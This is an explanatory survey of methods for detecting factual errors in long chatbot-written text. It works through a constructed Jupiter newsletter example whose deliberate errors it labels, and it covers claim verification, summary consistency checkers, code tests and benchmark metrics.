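# Detecting factual errors in long AI-written text when no claims or evidence are supplied

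## What a factuality checker is given and what it has to find

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. Researchers usually call these errors *hallucinations* and have built many programs to catch them, under names such as fact-checker, hallucination detector and factuality evaluator. Some of these factuality checkers compare a sentence with an encyclopaedia or search results. Others run the code a model wrote, redo its arithmetic, or measure how uncertain the model was as it produced each word.

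Many factuality checkers are given a single statement to judge, or a source document that a summary should match. But someone who asks a chatbot for an article gets several paragraphs with no list of checkable statements and no documents to check them against. A checker for such text has to find both the statements and the evidence itself.

*FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem with four terms. The *request* p is the question or instruction a user types, and the *response* r is the whole text the model returns. A *claim* c is one statement drawn from the response that can be true or false, and *evidence* e is whatever the claim is checked against. Earlier work mostly took its evidence from a trusted body of text, such as Wikipedia or the article being summarized. *FACTOOL* also accepts the result of running a program and the rules of arithmetic as evidence, so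 a wrong sum counts as the same kind of failure as a wrong date.

### A newsletter piece on Jupiter

A constructed example shows how these objects look in practice. A teacher asks a chatbot for a short piece on Jupiter for the school newsletter, with a little Python and something to read afterwards. The response is this:

> Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. The Earth is 150 million km from the Sun and Jupiter is 5.2 times as far away, and 5.2 × 150 million km is 870 million km. Galileo saw four of its moons in 1610. Run this to find out how long sunlight takes to get there:
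>
> ```python
> def light_minutes(km):
>     return km / 300_000
> ```
>
> To read more, try *The Banded Giant* by P. Quillmere (2018). No planet is lovelier through a small telescope.

The first sentence is false. In HyperPhysics' *Planetary Data*, an online reference table, Jupiter's density is 1.326 times that of water and Saturn's is 0.687 times, so Jupiter is nearly twice as dense. Chern and colleagues list this claim among those their checker misjudged. In the second sentence, the two distances are sound, but their product is 780 million km, and the table lists Jupiter at 778.6 million km.

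The sentence about Galileo is true. According to NASA's *410 Years Ago*, he noticed three points of light beside Jupiter on 7 January 1610 and a fourth later, and by 15 January he had concluded that they were moons. Taken out of the piece, though, the sentence no longer identifies the planet, and a search for "four of its moons" would turn up little useful evidence.

The function runs, but it returns seconds instead of the minutes indicated by its name, because it divides by the distance light travels in a second, about 300,000 km. For 780 million km it returns 2,600, when the right answer is about 43. A check that only tests whether the code runs would miss this error. The book and its author are invented for this example, but the reference is in the usual format and its wording gives no sign that they are made up. The last sentence is an opinion, which a checker should leave alone.

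### Three forms of the task

The same piece can give rise to three different jobs, depending on what the checker receives.

| Task | The checker receives | The checker must supply | On the Jupiter piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim verification | c, sometimes with e | a verdict, and e if it is missing | Is Jupiter less dense than Saturn? |
| Evidence entailment | e and a text | a verdict | Does this table of densities support the first sentence? |
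| Open-ended detection | p and r | the claims, evidence for each, and a verdict on each | What is wrong with this piece? |

Chern and colleagues observe that research had usually reduced factuality detection to one of the first two jobs, and that neither fits the writing people ask chatbots to do. An error in the newsletter can survive because the checker never picked out the claim, found no useful evidence, or had the right evidence but misjudged it. A test that supplies the claim cannot reveal the first kind of failure, and a test that also supplies the evidence cannot reveal the second.

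Detection methods also differ in the signals they use. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines fact verification as a function D(y, E), which takes a text y and a body of evidence E and returns the probability that y is false, whether a person or a machine wrote y. It defines hallucination detection as D(y, x, F, E), which adds the input x and a set of signals F from the model that generated the text, such as its uncertainty over each word or the agreement among several answers to the same question. Most hallucination detectors use F and rarely use E, so they can usually work without searching for evidence when none is supplied. But Belikova and Rykov (2026) caution in *Mycelium*, a comparison of detection benchmarks, that consistency between a model's answers is only an indirect proxy for factual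 support, so a detector that relies on it can miss errors the model makes consistently.

In July 2023, Chern and colleagues named three difficulties that any checker of whole responses has to deal with. One is that generative models can make errors in a widening range of tasks. The Jupiter piece mixes astronomy, multiplication, programming and a citation in under 100 words, and a checker designed for one of these is little help with the others.

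Long texts are also hard to check because they have no fixed unit of fact. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with nine kinds of request, uses different units for different tasks: the imported package in a program, the title of the paper in a list of references, a short independent statement in a summary. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of claims as a design decision for whoever builds the evaluation. They add that splitting a text into claims must preserve its expressed certainty, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims.

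The remaining difficulty is the shortage of explicit evidence. The teacher has no planetary table open, and the chatbot did not supply one.

### Faithful to a source, true of the world

Checking a text against a source does not settle whether the text is true, because the source may be wrong or out of date. NASA's page on Galileo, which dates from 2020, says Jupiter has 79 known moons. By March 2026 the count had reached 101, as Space.com reported in *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn*. An entailment checker given only the NASA page tests whether the page supports a summary, so it should pass a summary written today that says "Jupiter has 79 known moons", which is faithful to the page but false. It should flag one that says "Jupiter has 101 known moons", which is true but unfaithful, since nothing on the page supports it.

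*Faithfulness* is agreement with a given source, and *factuality* is agreement with the world or with the rules of a field such as arithmetic. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two in a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article did not support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents information in the article, and an *extrinsic* one adds information the article does not contain. For example, a model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London correctly gave the election year as 2016, which the article never mentioned.

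True additions like these were uncommon. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not in the source, were factually wrong. For those systems, information missing from the source was therefore usually false. This is probably less true of models that know more, because the pretrained models in the study had the highest share of true additions.

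The distinction can be written down exactly. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, take an answer a and a set of reference answers R, and define two labels for which 1 means "hallucinated":

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

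The symbol ⊨ means "provides sufficient evidence for", and ¬c is the denial of c. The first label, faithfulness, is 1 if the answer contains anything the reference doesn't support. The second is 1 if the answer contradicts the reference or includes a specific false detail. Both labels are 0 for a correct answer with no added detail, and 1 for a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail attached. They differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference omits, which only the faithfulness label counts as a hallucination.

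This is a practical problem because many benchmarks label a model's answer by comparing it with a short reference. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 question-and-answer pairs and compared them with automatic labels. Labelling methods close to strict faithfulness erred mainly by flagging answers that people had accepted. When they rewrote the instructions so that a language model judged factual correctness, agreement with the human labels improved for most combinations of judge and answering model.

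The right standard depends on the task. Liu and colleagues describe a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify its reference world, meaning the facts it counts as true, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Ravichander and colleagues do roughly this by fixing a single source of truth for each task, and they concede that a different source could lead to different verdicts.

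The standard for the Jupiter piece is factuality, since the teacher supplied no source. But a checker that searches the web can only compare a claim with the pages it finds. If the piece had mentioned 101 moons and the search had returned the NASA page from 2020, the checker would have had grounds to flag a true statement. In practice, the checker measures faithfulness to its search results, which approximates factuality only to the extent that those results are accurate and current.

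### How large a piece of text gets the verdict

*Granularity* is the size of the unit that a checker judges, which can be a span of words, a claim, a sentence or the whole response. The choice changes the Jupiter piece's error rate considerably. One reasonable division yields seven claims: the densities, the Earth's distance, the ratio 5.2, the product, Galileo's observation, the function and the book. Four of the seven are wrong, or 57%. If the checker judges sentences instead, counting the function as one unit and leaving out the opinion and the instruction to run the code, the rate rises to four of five, or 80%, because the two correct distance claims are in the same sentence as the wrong product. Judged as a whole, the response is wrong, and it would still be wrong if the book were its only error.

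That strict rule for whole responses is common. In *ToolHACE* (2026), a data set of answers that draw on outside tools, a response counts as hallucinated if it contains one hallucinated span. Chern and colleagues apply the same rule to claims in their question-answering data, where 56 of 233 claims (24%) were false and 27 of 50 responses (54%) contained a false claim. Both figures are correct, but the chatbot seems much more reliable to a reader who sees only the first.

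Spans are more precise, but their boundaries are harder to decide. In "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn", the error could be the word "less", the phrase "less dense than Saturn" or the entire sentence. Annotators face this choice constantly, and according to *Enoki* (2026), a paper on detection at several levels, they often mark correct words along with the error. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English answers that several people had annotated. In 22% of the cases where two annotators marked different stretches, one marking lay inside the other. They also scored one fixed prediction against annotations by character, word, entity and sentence, using the customary metric for each, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

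The unit can even decide which checker looks best. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, ran the same detectors over 6,461 responses from six kinds of task, with reference material supplied. A model fine-tuned on human-marked errors led when they scored spans, with 0.518 against 0.498 for GPT-5-mini working from a plain instruction. When they scored sentences, GPT-5-mini led with 0.691 against 0.638. (The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

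Small units do have one lasting advantage, which is that anyone can combine verdicts on spans or claims into a verdict on the whole response. If a checker reports only that the response contains an error, the teacher can't tell which sentence to cut.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Four measures are common in this field. When the aim is to find errors, *precision* is the share of a checker's flags that are real errors, and *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags. *Features as Rewards* (2026) defines them this way for a detector that reads a model's internal signals. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is low whenever either is low. *AUROC* applies to checkers that give each item a risk score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen true item, so random guessing gives 50%.

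Papers differ on which class they call positive. Chern and colleagues treat a true claim as positive, while *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats a hallucinated claim as positive. Su and colleagues give false texts the label 1 but call them negative samples. Precision, recall and F1 depend on the convention, but AUROC stays the same if the scores are reversed along with the labels.

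Suppose a checker reads the seven claims about Jupiter, flags the density and the product as errors, and passes the other five. If errors count as positives, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%. If true claims count as positives, the same verdicts give a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 75%. The precision is 60% because three of the five claims it passed are true.

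The gap grows when most claims are true. A checker that approved all 233 of Chern and colleagues' question-answering claims without examining them would have an F1 of 86% under their convention but catch none of the 56 errors.

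## Where factual claims appear in what people ask chatbots to write

The teacher in the Jupiter example asked for a newsletter piece and got one that contained false statements. Many people also ask chatbots to write for them. Writing accounted for 21.4% of the messages adults sent to ChatGPT from personal accounts in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The largest category, at 28.1%, was practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Only about one message in five was a request for information similar to a web search (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

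These figures come from OpenAI's public release *Signals individual data* (2026), for which a language model sorted a million messages a month. The release leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, so it probably understates office work and programming. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a similar mix in an independent collection of 202,590 conversations, which 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had exported from their own accounts. Using OpenAI's categories, they found 28.8% practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information and 21.5% writing.

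Requests can also be sorted by purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) divided messages into asking, doing and expressing. "Doing" means that the user wants the chatbot to produce something, such as a draft, a plan or a program. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts asking at 49% of messages, doing at 40% and expressing at 11%. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as they are elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

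Even the expressive conversations often require facts. One of the two researchers in the four-country study read 400 of them in full, and in nearly all of them the user also asked for information, advice or help with a task. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does.

Within the chat, few users challenge what they read. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which follows a panel of ChatGPT users in the United States, found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics and introduced an outside source in 0.36%. These figures exclude any checking done outside the chat, such as with a search engine.

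### Claims in 3,000 real conversations

Usage statistics describe requests and give little information about what the replies contain. In *WILDCLAIMS*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) studied replies from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release. They kept the English conversations, removed those about maths or coding (about a fifth), and drew 3,000 of the rest at random. These contain 7,587 replies, averaging 219 words.

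GPT-4.1 labelled each user message with one task. Information seeking was the most common, at 33.5%, so about two-thirds of the messages were not explicit requests for information. The other tasks were creative writing (18.8%), editing (15.8%), reasoning (9.9%), role playing (3.1%), planning (2.5%), brainstorming (2.3%), advice seeking (1.2%) and data analysis (0.4%), and the remaining 12.6% fell into a catch-all category.

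A request for an article about Jupiter calls for both writing and facts, so a single label per conversation misses some overlap. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) gave each conversation every label that applied, and found content generation in 77.4% of its WildChat sample and information retrieval in 33.5%.

Joko and colleagues give three examples of claims that arrive without a question about them:

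- A user asks for a fake lawsuit for two dollars over a punch in an Ontario park. The chatbot drafts a court filing under the "Torture Act, RSO 1990, c T.21", a law that does not exist.
- A freelancer asks for a better profile on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The rewritten profile makes statements about what several sales and customer-management programs do.
- A user imagines English knights visiting Japan in the 14th century. The reply describes the samurai's "Bushido Code" and Japanese bowing etiquette as things the knights would have met.

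### Which claims are worth checking

To count such claims, Joko and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 split the replies into statements using two published methods, a simple prompt and VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. Together the methods produced 121,905 claims. Many, such as "Cows drink water", were too obvious to need checking, so the researchers defined a claim as *check-worthy* if it is a factual assertion that is worth checking and that requires outside sources to verify.

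Two of the researchers applied this definition by hand to 100 claims from each method, with every claim in a set taken from a different conversation, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 40% of the simple prompt's claims and 64% of VeriScore's to be check-worthy. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.672 between the first two researchers on the simple prompt's claims and 0.580 on VeriScore's. Given the reported proportions, this means they agreed on about 84 and 80 of the 100 claims, respectively.

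| | Simple prompt | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Average claims per conversation | 10.4 | 30.3 |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Check-worthy share, judged by hand | 40% | 64% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, conservative estimate | 18% | 51% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, looser estimate | 41.3% | 76.4% |

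The conservative estimate treats every conversation as having at most one claim. For the simple prompt, 45.1% of conversations had a claim and 40% of the sampled claims were check-worthy, so an estimated 18% of conversations (0.451 × 0.40) had a check-worthy claim. The same calculation for VeriScore gives 51%. Both estimates are deliberately low, because a conversation with 10 or 30 claims is more likely to include at least one worth checking. The samples are small, and sampling error alone could move the first estimate by about 4 percentage points and the second by about 7.

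For the looser estimate, GPT-4.1 classified all 121,905 claims using two prompts, and a claim counted if either prompt marked it as check-worthy. This gave 76.4%, or 2,291 of the 3,000 conversations. The model applied a looser standard than the researchers, who had judged 23% of the claims it marked in the VeriScore sample not worth checking. If VeriScore's list of claims is accepted, the true share is probably between 51% and 76%.

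The extraction method matters at least as much as the definition of check-worthiness. VeriScore found nearly three times as many claims as the simple prompt in the same replies, and a conversation can't count under either estimate if the method extracts no claims from it.

All of these numbers measure how often claims occur. Joko and colleagues did not verify the claims, so the percentages indicate how much work a checker would have but not how many errors it would find.

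### How typical WildChat is

The conversations are also old for the field. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), the first WildChat release contains conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Newer models may well put a different number of claims in a reply.

WildChat's users are unusual too. They used a free chatbot that required no account, hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this attracted people who were more technically minded than average, lived in countries without ChatGPT, or wanted to test the model's limits with explicit content. They found requests for fiction in 34% of 573,453 English conversations. The share fell to 7.1% when they counted only one conversation per user, because 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction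 conversations.

Role play shows a similar skew. It accounts for 3.1% of messages in the *WILDCLAIMS* sample, while United Nations University, summarising the 2025 study of ChatGPT use, puts games and role play together at 0.4%. WildChat's exact task mix therefore shouldn't be generalised to all chatbots. The broader finding that writing and advice are at least as common as looking things up is better supported, since it also appears in OpenAI's own data and the donated conversations.

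### The requests in standard test sets

Researchers mostly measure the factuality of long responses on a narrower range of requests than people send to chatbots. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses six test sets that are typical of the field. One has 183 requests that read "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name from Wikipedia. Another, LongFact, has questions that GPT-4 wrote about particular concepts and objects, each meant to draw an answer of several paragraphs. Some of the others start from real users' requests but keep only those suited to testing factuality. AlpacaFact, for instance, keeps the 241 fact-seeking instructions from a collection of 805.

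Test builders also ask for detail in their prompts. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, a study of hallucinated names, dates and citations, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built an expanded version of LongFact with ten times as many prompts, covering famous people, court cases, references and specialist topics. They gave each question an extra line that begins "Provide as many specific details and examples as possible".

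The result is text with far more claims. In tests by Chen and colleagues, replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged about 46 claims by VeriScore's count, while the WildChat replies averaged 12.0 by the same method. The comparison is rough because both the models that wrote the replies and the models that extracted the claims differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of an almost fourfold gap.

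These test sets are useful because nearly every sentence of a biography can be checked, and at least one source of evidence is easy to find for a person with a Wikipedia page. Requests that call for many facts also produce enough errors to compare detectors. But the test sets do little to measure whether a detector can recognize sentences that don't need checking, which is a large part of the task when the response is a cover letter or a short story.

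It is also hard to build a factuality test from ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues first tried using a language model to pick fact-seeking questions out of WildChat for their training data. The model was unreliable and let through many poor prompts, so they had another model write 7,000 synthetic prompts in the style of real requests. A newer test set, *WildSEEK* (2026), draws on WildChat and three other collections of real queries, but it is also limited to information seeking, so the freelancer's profile and the lawsuit would not fit in it.

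### When a false sentence is not an error

Test builders have a good reason to avoid fiction, drafts and opinion: a sentence in them can be false without being a mistake. For example, one WildChat user repeatedly asked for stories in which a news editor named Meredith Lexington travels back to the 1990s. A checker that flagged her time travel as a factual error would be useless.

Leaving out fiction altogether doesn't work either. The user who wrote about knights in Japan asked for a realistic account based on what is known about both countries in the 14th century. The knight who falls in love with a Japanese lady is invented, as the user wanted, but whether the samurai of that century had a Bushido code is a question about history. A checker has to treat the two differently, even though they appear in the same conversation.

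Recognising a request for fiction seems to be the easier part. Gupta and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, to identify such requests from the first three exchanges of each conversation. Measured against their own labels for 300 conversations, its precision was 97% and its recall 94%. They also agreed with one another more closely (an average kappa of 0.90) than the *WILDCLAIMS* annotators did about check-worthiness. But some cases were borderline. One user asked for a character profile of Pamela Anderson, a real actress. A reply could mix her actual career with invented traits, and the label "fiction" would not help a checker separate them.

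Drafts raise a different difficulty, because the truth of a sentence may depend on what the user does with it. The invented lawsuit was supposed to be fake, so made-up parties and a made-up punch are fine. The Torture Act is harmless in a joke between friends, but it could mislead someone who uses the document as a model for a real claim, and a checker can't tell from the request which use is intended. The freelancer's profile includes the sentence "I offer a solid understanding of CRM tools". A checker can look up what those tools do, but only the freelancer knows whether the sentence is true, so the most the checker can sensibly do is ask the user to confirm it.

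About two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, modify or translate text the user supplied, according to United Nations University. If the original contains a false date, an accurate translation will repeat it, so the response will be faithful to its source but factually wrong. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation name its reference world, but chatbot users almost never name one, so a checker has to infer it from the request. For a translation, the checker might reasonably pass the sentence as a translation and mention the false date separately.

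Opinion writing is simpler in principle. No evidence can prove false a letter's position that a town should close its high street to cars, but if the letter cites a fall in accidents in another town, that figure is either right or wrong. A checker has to separate the opinion from the factual claim, and the two often appear in the same sentence.

It is unclear how well current methods distinguish factual claims from events in a story. By the looser count, 57.7% of creative-writing turns contained a check-worthy claim when VeriScore extracted the claims, compared with 70.2% of all turns. With the simple prompt, the shares were almost equal, at 41.3% and 41.1%. GPT-4.1 was given the earlier conversation, so it could in principle tell a story from a report. But Joko and colleagues compared its judgements with their own for all tasks together, so an unknown part of the 57.7% may be turns whose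 only check-worthy claims describe fictional events.

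## Checkers built for one task: claims, summaries and code

Most factuality checkers need an isolated claim, a source document or a set of tests, and the teacher with the newsletter piece has none of these. Much of the work on these checkers dates from 2018 to 2024. Its scores are out of date because they come from models far weaker than today's, but current checkers still follow similar designs.

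### Claims checked against an encyclopaedia

A chatbot's answer to a factual question is often a single claim, which a checker can look up. In *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues set out an influential design for such checkers and released 185,445 claims for training and testing them. Annotators took facts from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and altered many of them, for example by adding a negation or swapping one name for another. Annotators who didn't know a claim's source sentence then labelled it *Supported* or *Refuted* if they found Wikipedia sentences that settled it, and *NotEnoughInfo* otherwise.

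The checker retrieves the Wikipedia pages whose words best match the claim, giving more weight to rare words. It ranks the sentences on those pages the same way and keeps the closest matches. A classifier then compares the claim with those sentences and outputs one of the three labels. In 2018 this procedure got 50.91% of the labels right, compared with about 33% for guessing. The figure fell to 31.87% when Thorne and colleagues also required the right evidence for every claim labelled Supported or Refuted. Picking out the evidence sentences was the hardest step.

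Newer systems search the live web instead. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) used a model with only 4 billion parameters to plan searches, summarise the pages, search again and give a verdict. It reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. The two scores are not comparable, because the claims and labels differ.

The label NotEnoughInfo describes the evidence, and a claim that gets it may be true or false. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Shakira is Canadian". A page that describes her as a Colombian singer doesn't refute this, since a person can have two nationalities, so they told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo. The label is sensible, but it gives the teacher little help with the invented book by P. Quillmere, because a real book that Wikipedia doesn't mention would get the same label.

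The design also requires a claim that somebody has already isolated and made clear. FEVER's claims average 9.4 words and punctuation marks, and each is about a single fact. Thorne and colleagues left out the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous. A checker of whole responses can't discard a sentence like "Galileo saw four of its moons in 1610" just because "its" is unclear.

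### Summaries checked against their source

A summary checker can use the summarised document as evidence, so it doesn't need to search for any. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues introduced one such checker, FactCC, in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). It takes the whole document and one sentence of the summary, and outputs "consistent" or "inconsistent".

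Paying people to label enough training examples would have cost too much, so Kryściński and colleagues used rules to generate them from sentences in news articles. They translated sentences into another language and back to make consistent examples, and negated sentences or swapped a name, number or pronoun to make inconsistent ones. One swap changed a $12.6 million lien to $3.45 million.

FactCC therefore depends on real errors resembling the artificial ones. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) argues that simulating every type of error is hard. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), FactCC also fails on summaries that heavily reword their source.

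Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compared answers instead of sentences. Their checker, QAGS, picks out names and noun phrases in the summary and generates questions to which these are the answers. It then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. If X is the source, Y the summary, q₁ to q_K the questions, and a(q, T) the answer to q found in text T, the score is

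$$\text{QAGS}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{F1}\big(a(q_k, X),\ a(q_k, Y)\big)$$

Here F1 measures how many words the two answers share. For example, a summary of a rugby report says Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. The answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is "Kevin Sinfield" according to the summary but "Joel Moon" according to the report. This mismatch lowers the score and shows where the error is.

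Wang and colleagues used 20 questions per summary and compared the scores with human judgements. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation was 0.545, against 0.297 for the best measure based on shared words. On BBC summaries from the XSUM data set, which reword their articles more, the correlation was only 0.175.

QAGS can miss an error that none of its questions target. In "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn", the mistake is arguably the word "less", which QAGS would not target because it is neither a name nor a noun phrase. A question about one of the planets could still expose the error. For "Which planet is less dense than Saturn?", the checker would find "Jupiter" in the newsletter but no such planet in a table of densities.

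### Small verifiers

Checkers of this kind now work on any pairing of a document and a claim, including answers that a chatbot writes from retrieved pages. The best-known is MiniCheck, a family of small models released in 2024 and trained largely on synthetic examples. Its smaller versions need little computing power and perform comparably to much larger models. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), one of them scored an F1 of 0.827 on about 3,000 claims from biographies, while GPT-4o scored 0.840. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared MiniCheck with GPT-4o on 11 data sets. MiniCheck scored higher on six, the same on two and lower on three.

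Those 11 data sets make up LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark with a leaderboard that ranks checkers by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 a model with 27 billion parameters had the best published average, about 79.5%, and one with 9 billion reached 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, sold by a company they founded, scored 79.51%, which they describe as statistically level with the leader.

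A checker can score well on average and still miss many unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson measured two commercial models that their system uses, and both accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about two-thirds of unsupported ones. The gap was widest for news summaries several sentences long, where a single wrong detail is easy to miss among correct ones. The better model caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the full system, which also checks a summary sentence by sentence, caught 33.

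*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) found the same weakness in HHEM, another small verifier. HHEM caught 67.2% of wrong answers to questions but only 32.2% of wrong summaries, because it gave each summary a single score and most of the sentences were correct. Splitting the summaries into segments improved detection. A newsletter piece also mixes true and false sentences, so a verifier that judges it as a whole is likely to be too lenient.

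### Marking the unsupported words

For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues had people mark the exact words at fault in nearly 18,000 responses. Six models wrote the responses using passages that answer a question, data about a restaurant or bar, or a news article. The annotators labeled each marked span as either contradicting the source material or adding baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common than contradictions.

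Niu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-13B, a small open model, to output the faulty spans in a response. It scored an F1 of 78.7% at deciding whether a response contained a hallucination and 52.7% at locating the words. GPT-4-turbo, given a written prompt, scored 63.4% and 28.3%. Both models are now old, but locating errors was still hard in 2025, when Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues asked four large models to describe each error in a set of summaries (*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*). The best reached an F1 of 67%.

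RAGTruth requires strict faithfulness to the source. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the data don't mention it, the annotators mark the statement as a hallucination, even though it may be true. They also tag such cases so that anyone with a different standard can treat them differently. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that large models tend not to flag a detail that is missing from the source if it is true and matches what they learned in training. That is a mistake in a faithfulness test, but it would often be the right verdict for the teacher.

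### Programs checked against tests

A computer can check code more directly by running it, without a language model having to weigh evidence. A test pairs an input x with the output y that a correct program should return. A program P passes the test if P(x) = y, and a test suite accepts P only if P passes every test.

The newsletter's function should return the number of minutes light takes to travel a given distance in kilometres. At the speed the function uses, light travels 18 million km in a minute, so a sensible test is that `light_minutes(18_000_000)` equals 1. The function fails this test because it returns 60, the time in seconds. If the only test were that `light_minutes(0)` equals 0, the function would pass, because zero seconds is also zero minutes.

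Tests can also reject good code. If a corrected function used the more exact speed of light, 299,792.458 km per second, it would return about 1.0007 for 18 million km and fail a test that required exactly 1. The quality of a test suite depends on how well its author understands what the program should do. The teacher has no test suite, so *FACTOOL* would generate its own tests.

A simpler check looks for packages that don't exist. Programs often import packages, which are collections of code that other people have published, and a language model can make up a plausible name for one. The checker looks up each imported package in a public registry, such as the Python Package Index. It can also check whether a real package contains the function that the program calls.

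If the Jupiter code had begun with `import quillmere_planets`, a lookup should have caught the invented package. The actual function imports nothing, so the lookup misses the error in the units. A lookup can also raise false alarms. For example, a program may import `cv2`, which comes from a package listed as `opencv-python`, and a company's private packages may not appear in a public registry. Even when a package is listed, it may not be the right one, since somebody may have registered the invented name, possibly with harmful code inside.

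*ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) checks written descriptions of Java programs against the code. It parses the program to list its variables, functions and other named parts, and uses a language model to find the names that the description mentions. Any name without a match in the code is suspect. For each match, a language model judges whether the description is right about that part. The method reached an F1 of 73%. One description it was designed to catch says that a function called `getJobID` connects to a database to find a job's number, when the function only returns −1.

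The name `light_minutes` could easily lead a chatbot to make the same mistake and say that the function returns minutes. Maharaj and colleagues' method should flag that description, because it checks descriptions against the code. For the teacher, though, the error would be in the code.

### The Jupiter piece under each design

The table shows how each kind of checker should handle the newsletter, judging by the checker's design. It assumes that someone has already split the newsletter into parts and, for the middle column, supplied HyperPhysics' table of planetary data as the source.

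| Part of the piece | Claim verifier using Wikipedia | Source checker using the planetary table | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter is less dense than Saturn (false) | Refutes it, if the retrieved sentences give both densities | Flags it | Cannot accept it |
| 5.2 × 150 million km is 870 million km (false) | Probably answers NotEnoughInfo, as no page is likely to state the product | Flags it if it connects the product with Jupiter's listed distance | Cannot accept it as prose |
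| Galileo saw four of its moons in 1610 (true) | May support it once somebody replaces "its" with "Jupiter's" | Wrongly flags it | Cannot accept it |
| The function (returns seconds) | Cannot accept it | Cannot accept it | Catches the error with a good test, misses it with a weak one |
| *The Banded Giant* (invented) | Answers NotEnoughInfo | Flags it | Cannot accept it |
| No planet is lovelier (opinion) | Answers NotEnoughInfo | Wrongly flags it | Cannot accept it |

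The source checker would flag any book, because the planetary table lists none, so its apparent success with this one does not show that it can detect errors. It flags Galileo's discovery for the same reason. The teacher cannot tell the two flags apart, and acting on both would mean deleting the true sentence about Galileo.

### Why they fail outside their task

Some of these failures happen because an input is missing. The test suite can't check the function until somebody writes tests, and the source checker can't run without a source. Finding or creating the missing input fixes these failures without changing the checker.

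The checker flags the Galileo sentence for a different reason. It has a source and applies its rule correctly, but the rule tests faithfulness to the table, and the teacher wants to check factuality. A more accurate checker of the same kind would flag the sentence more reliably. Better evidence would help only to the extent that it covers what the response mentions.

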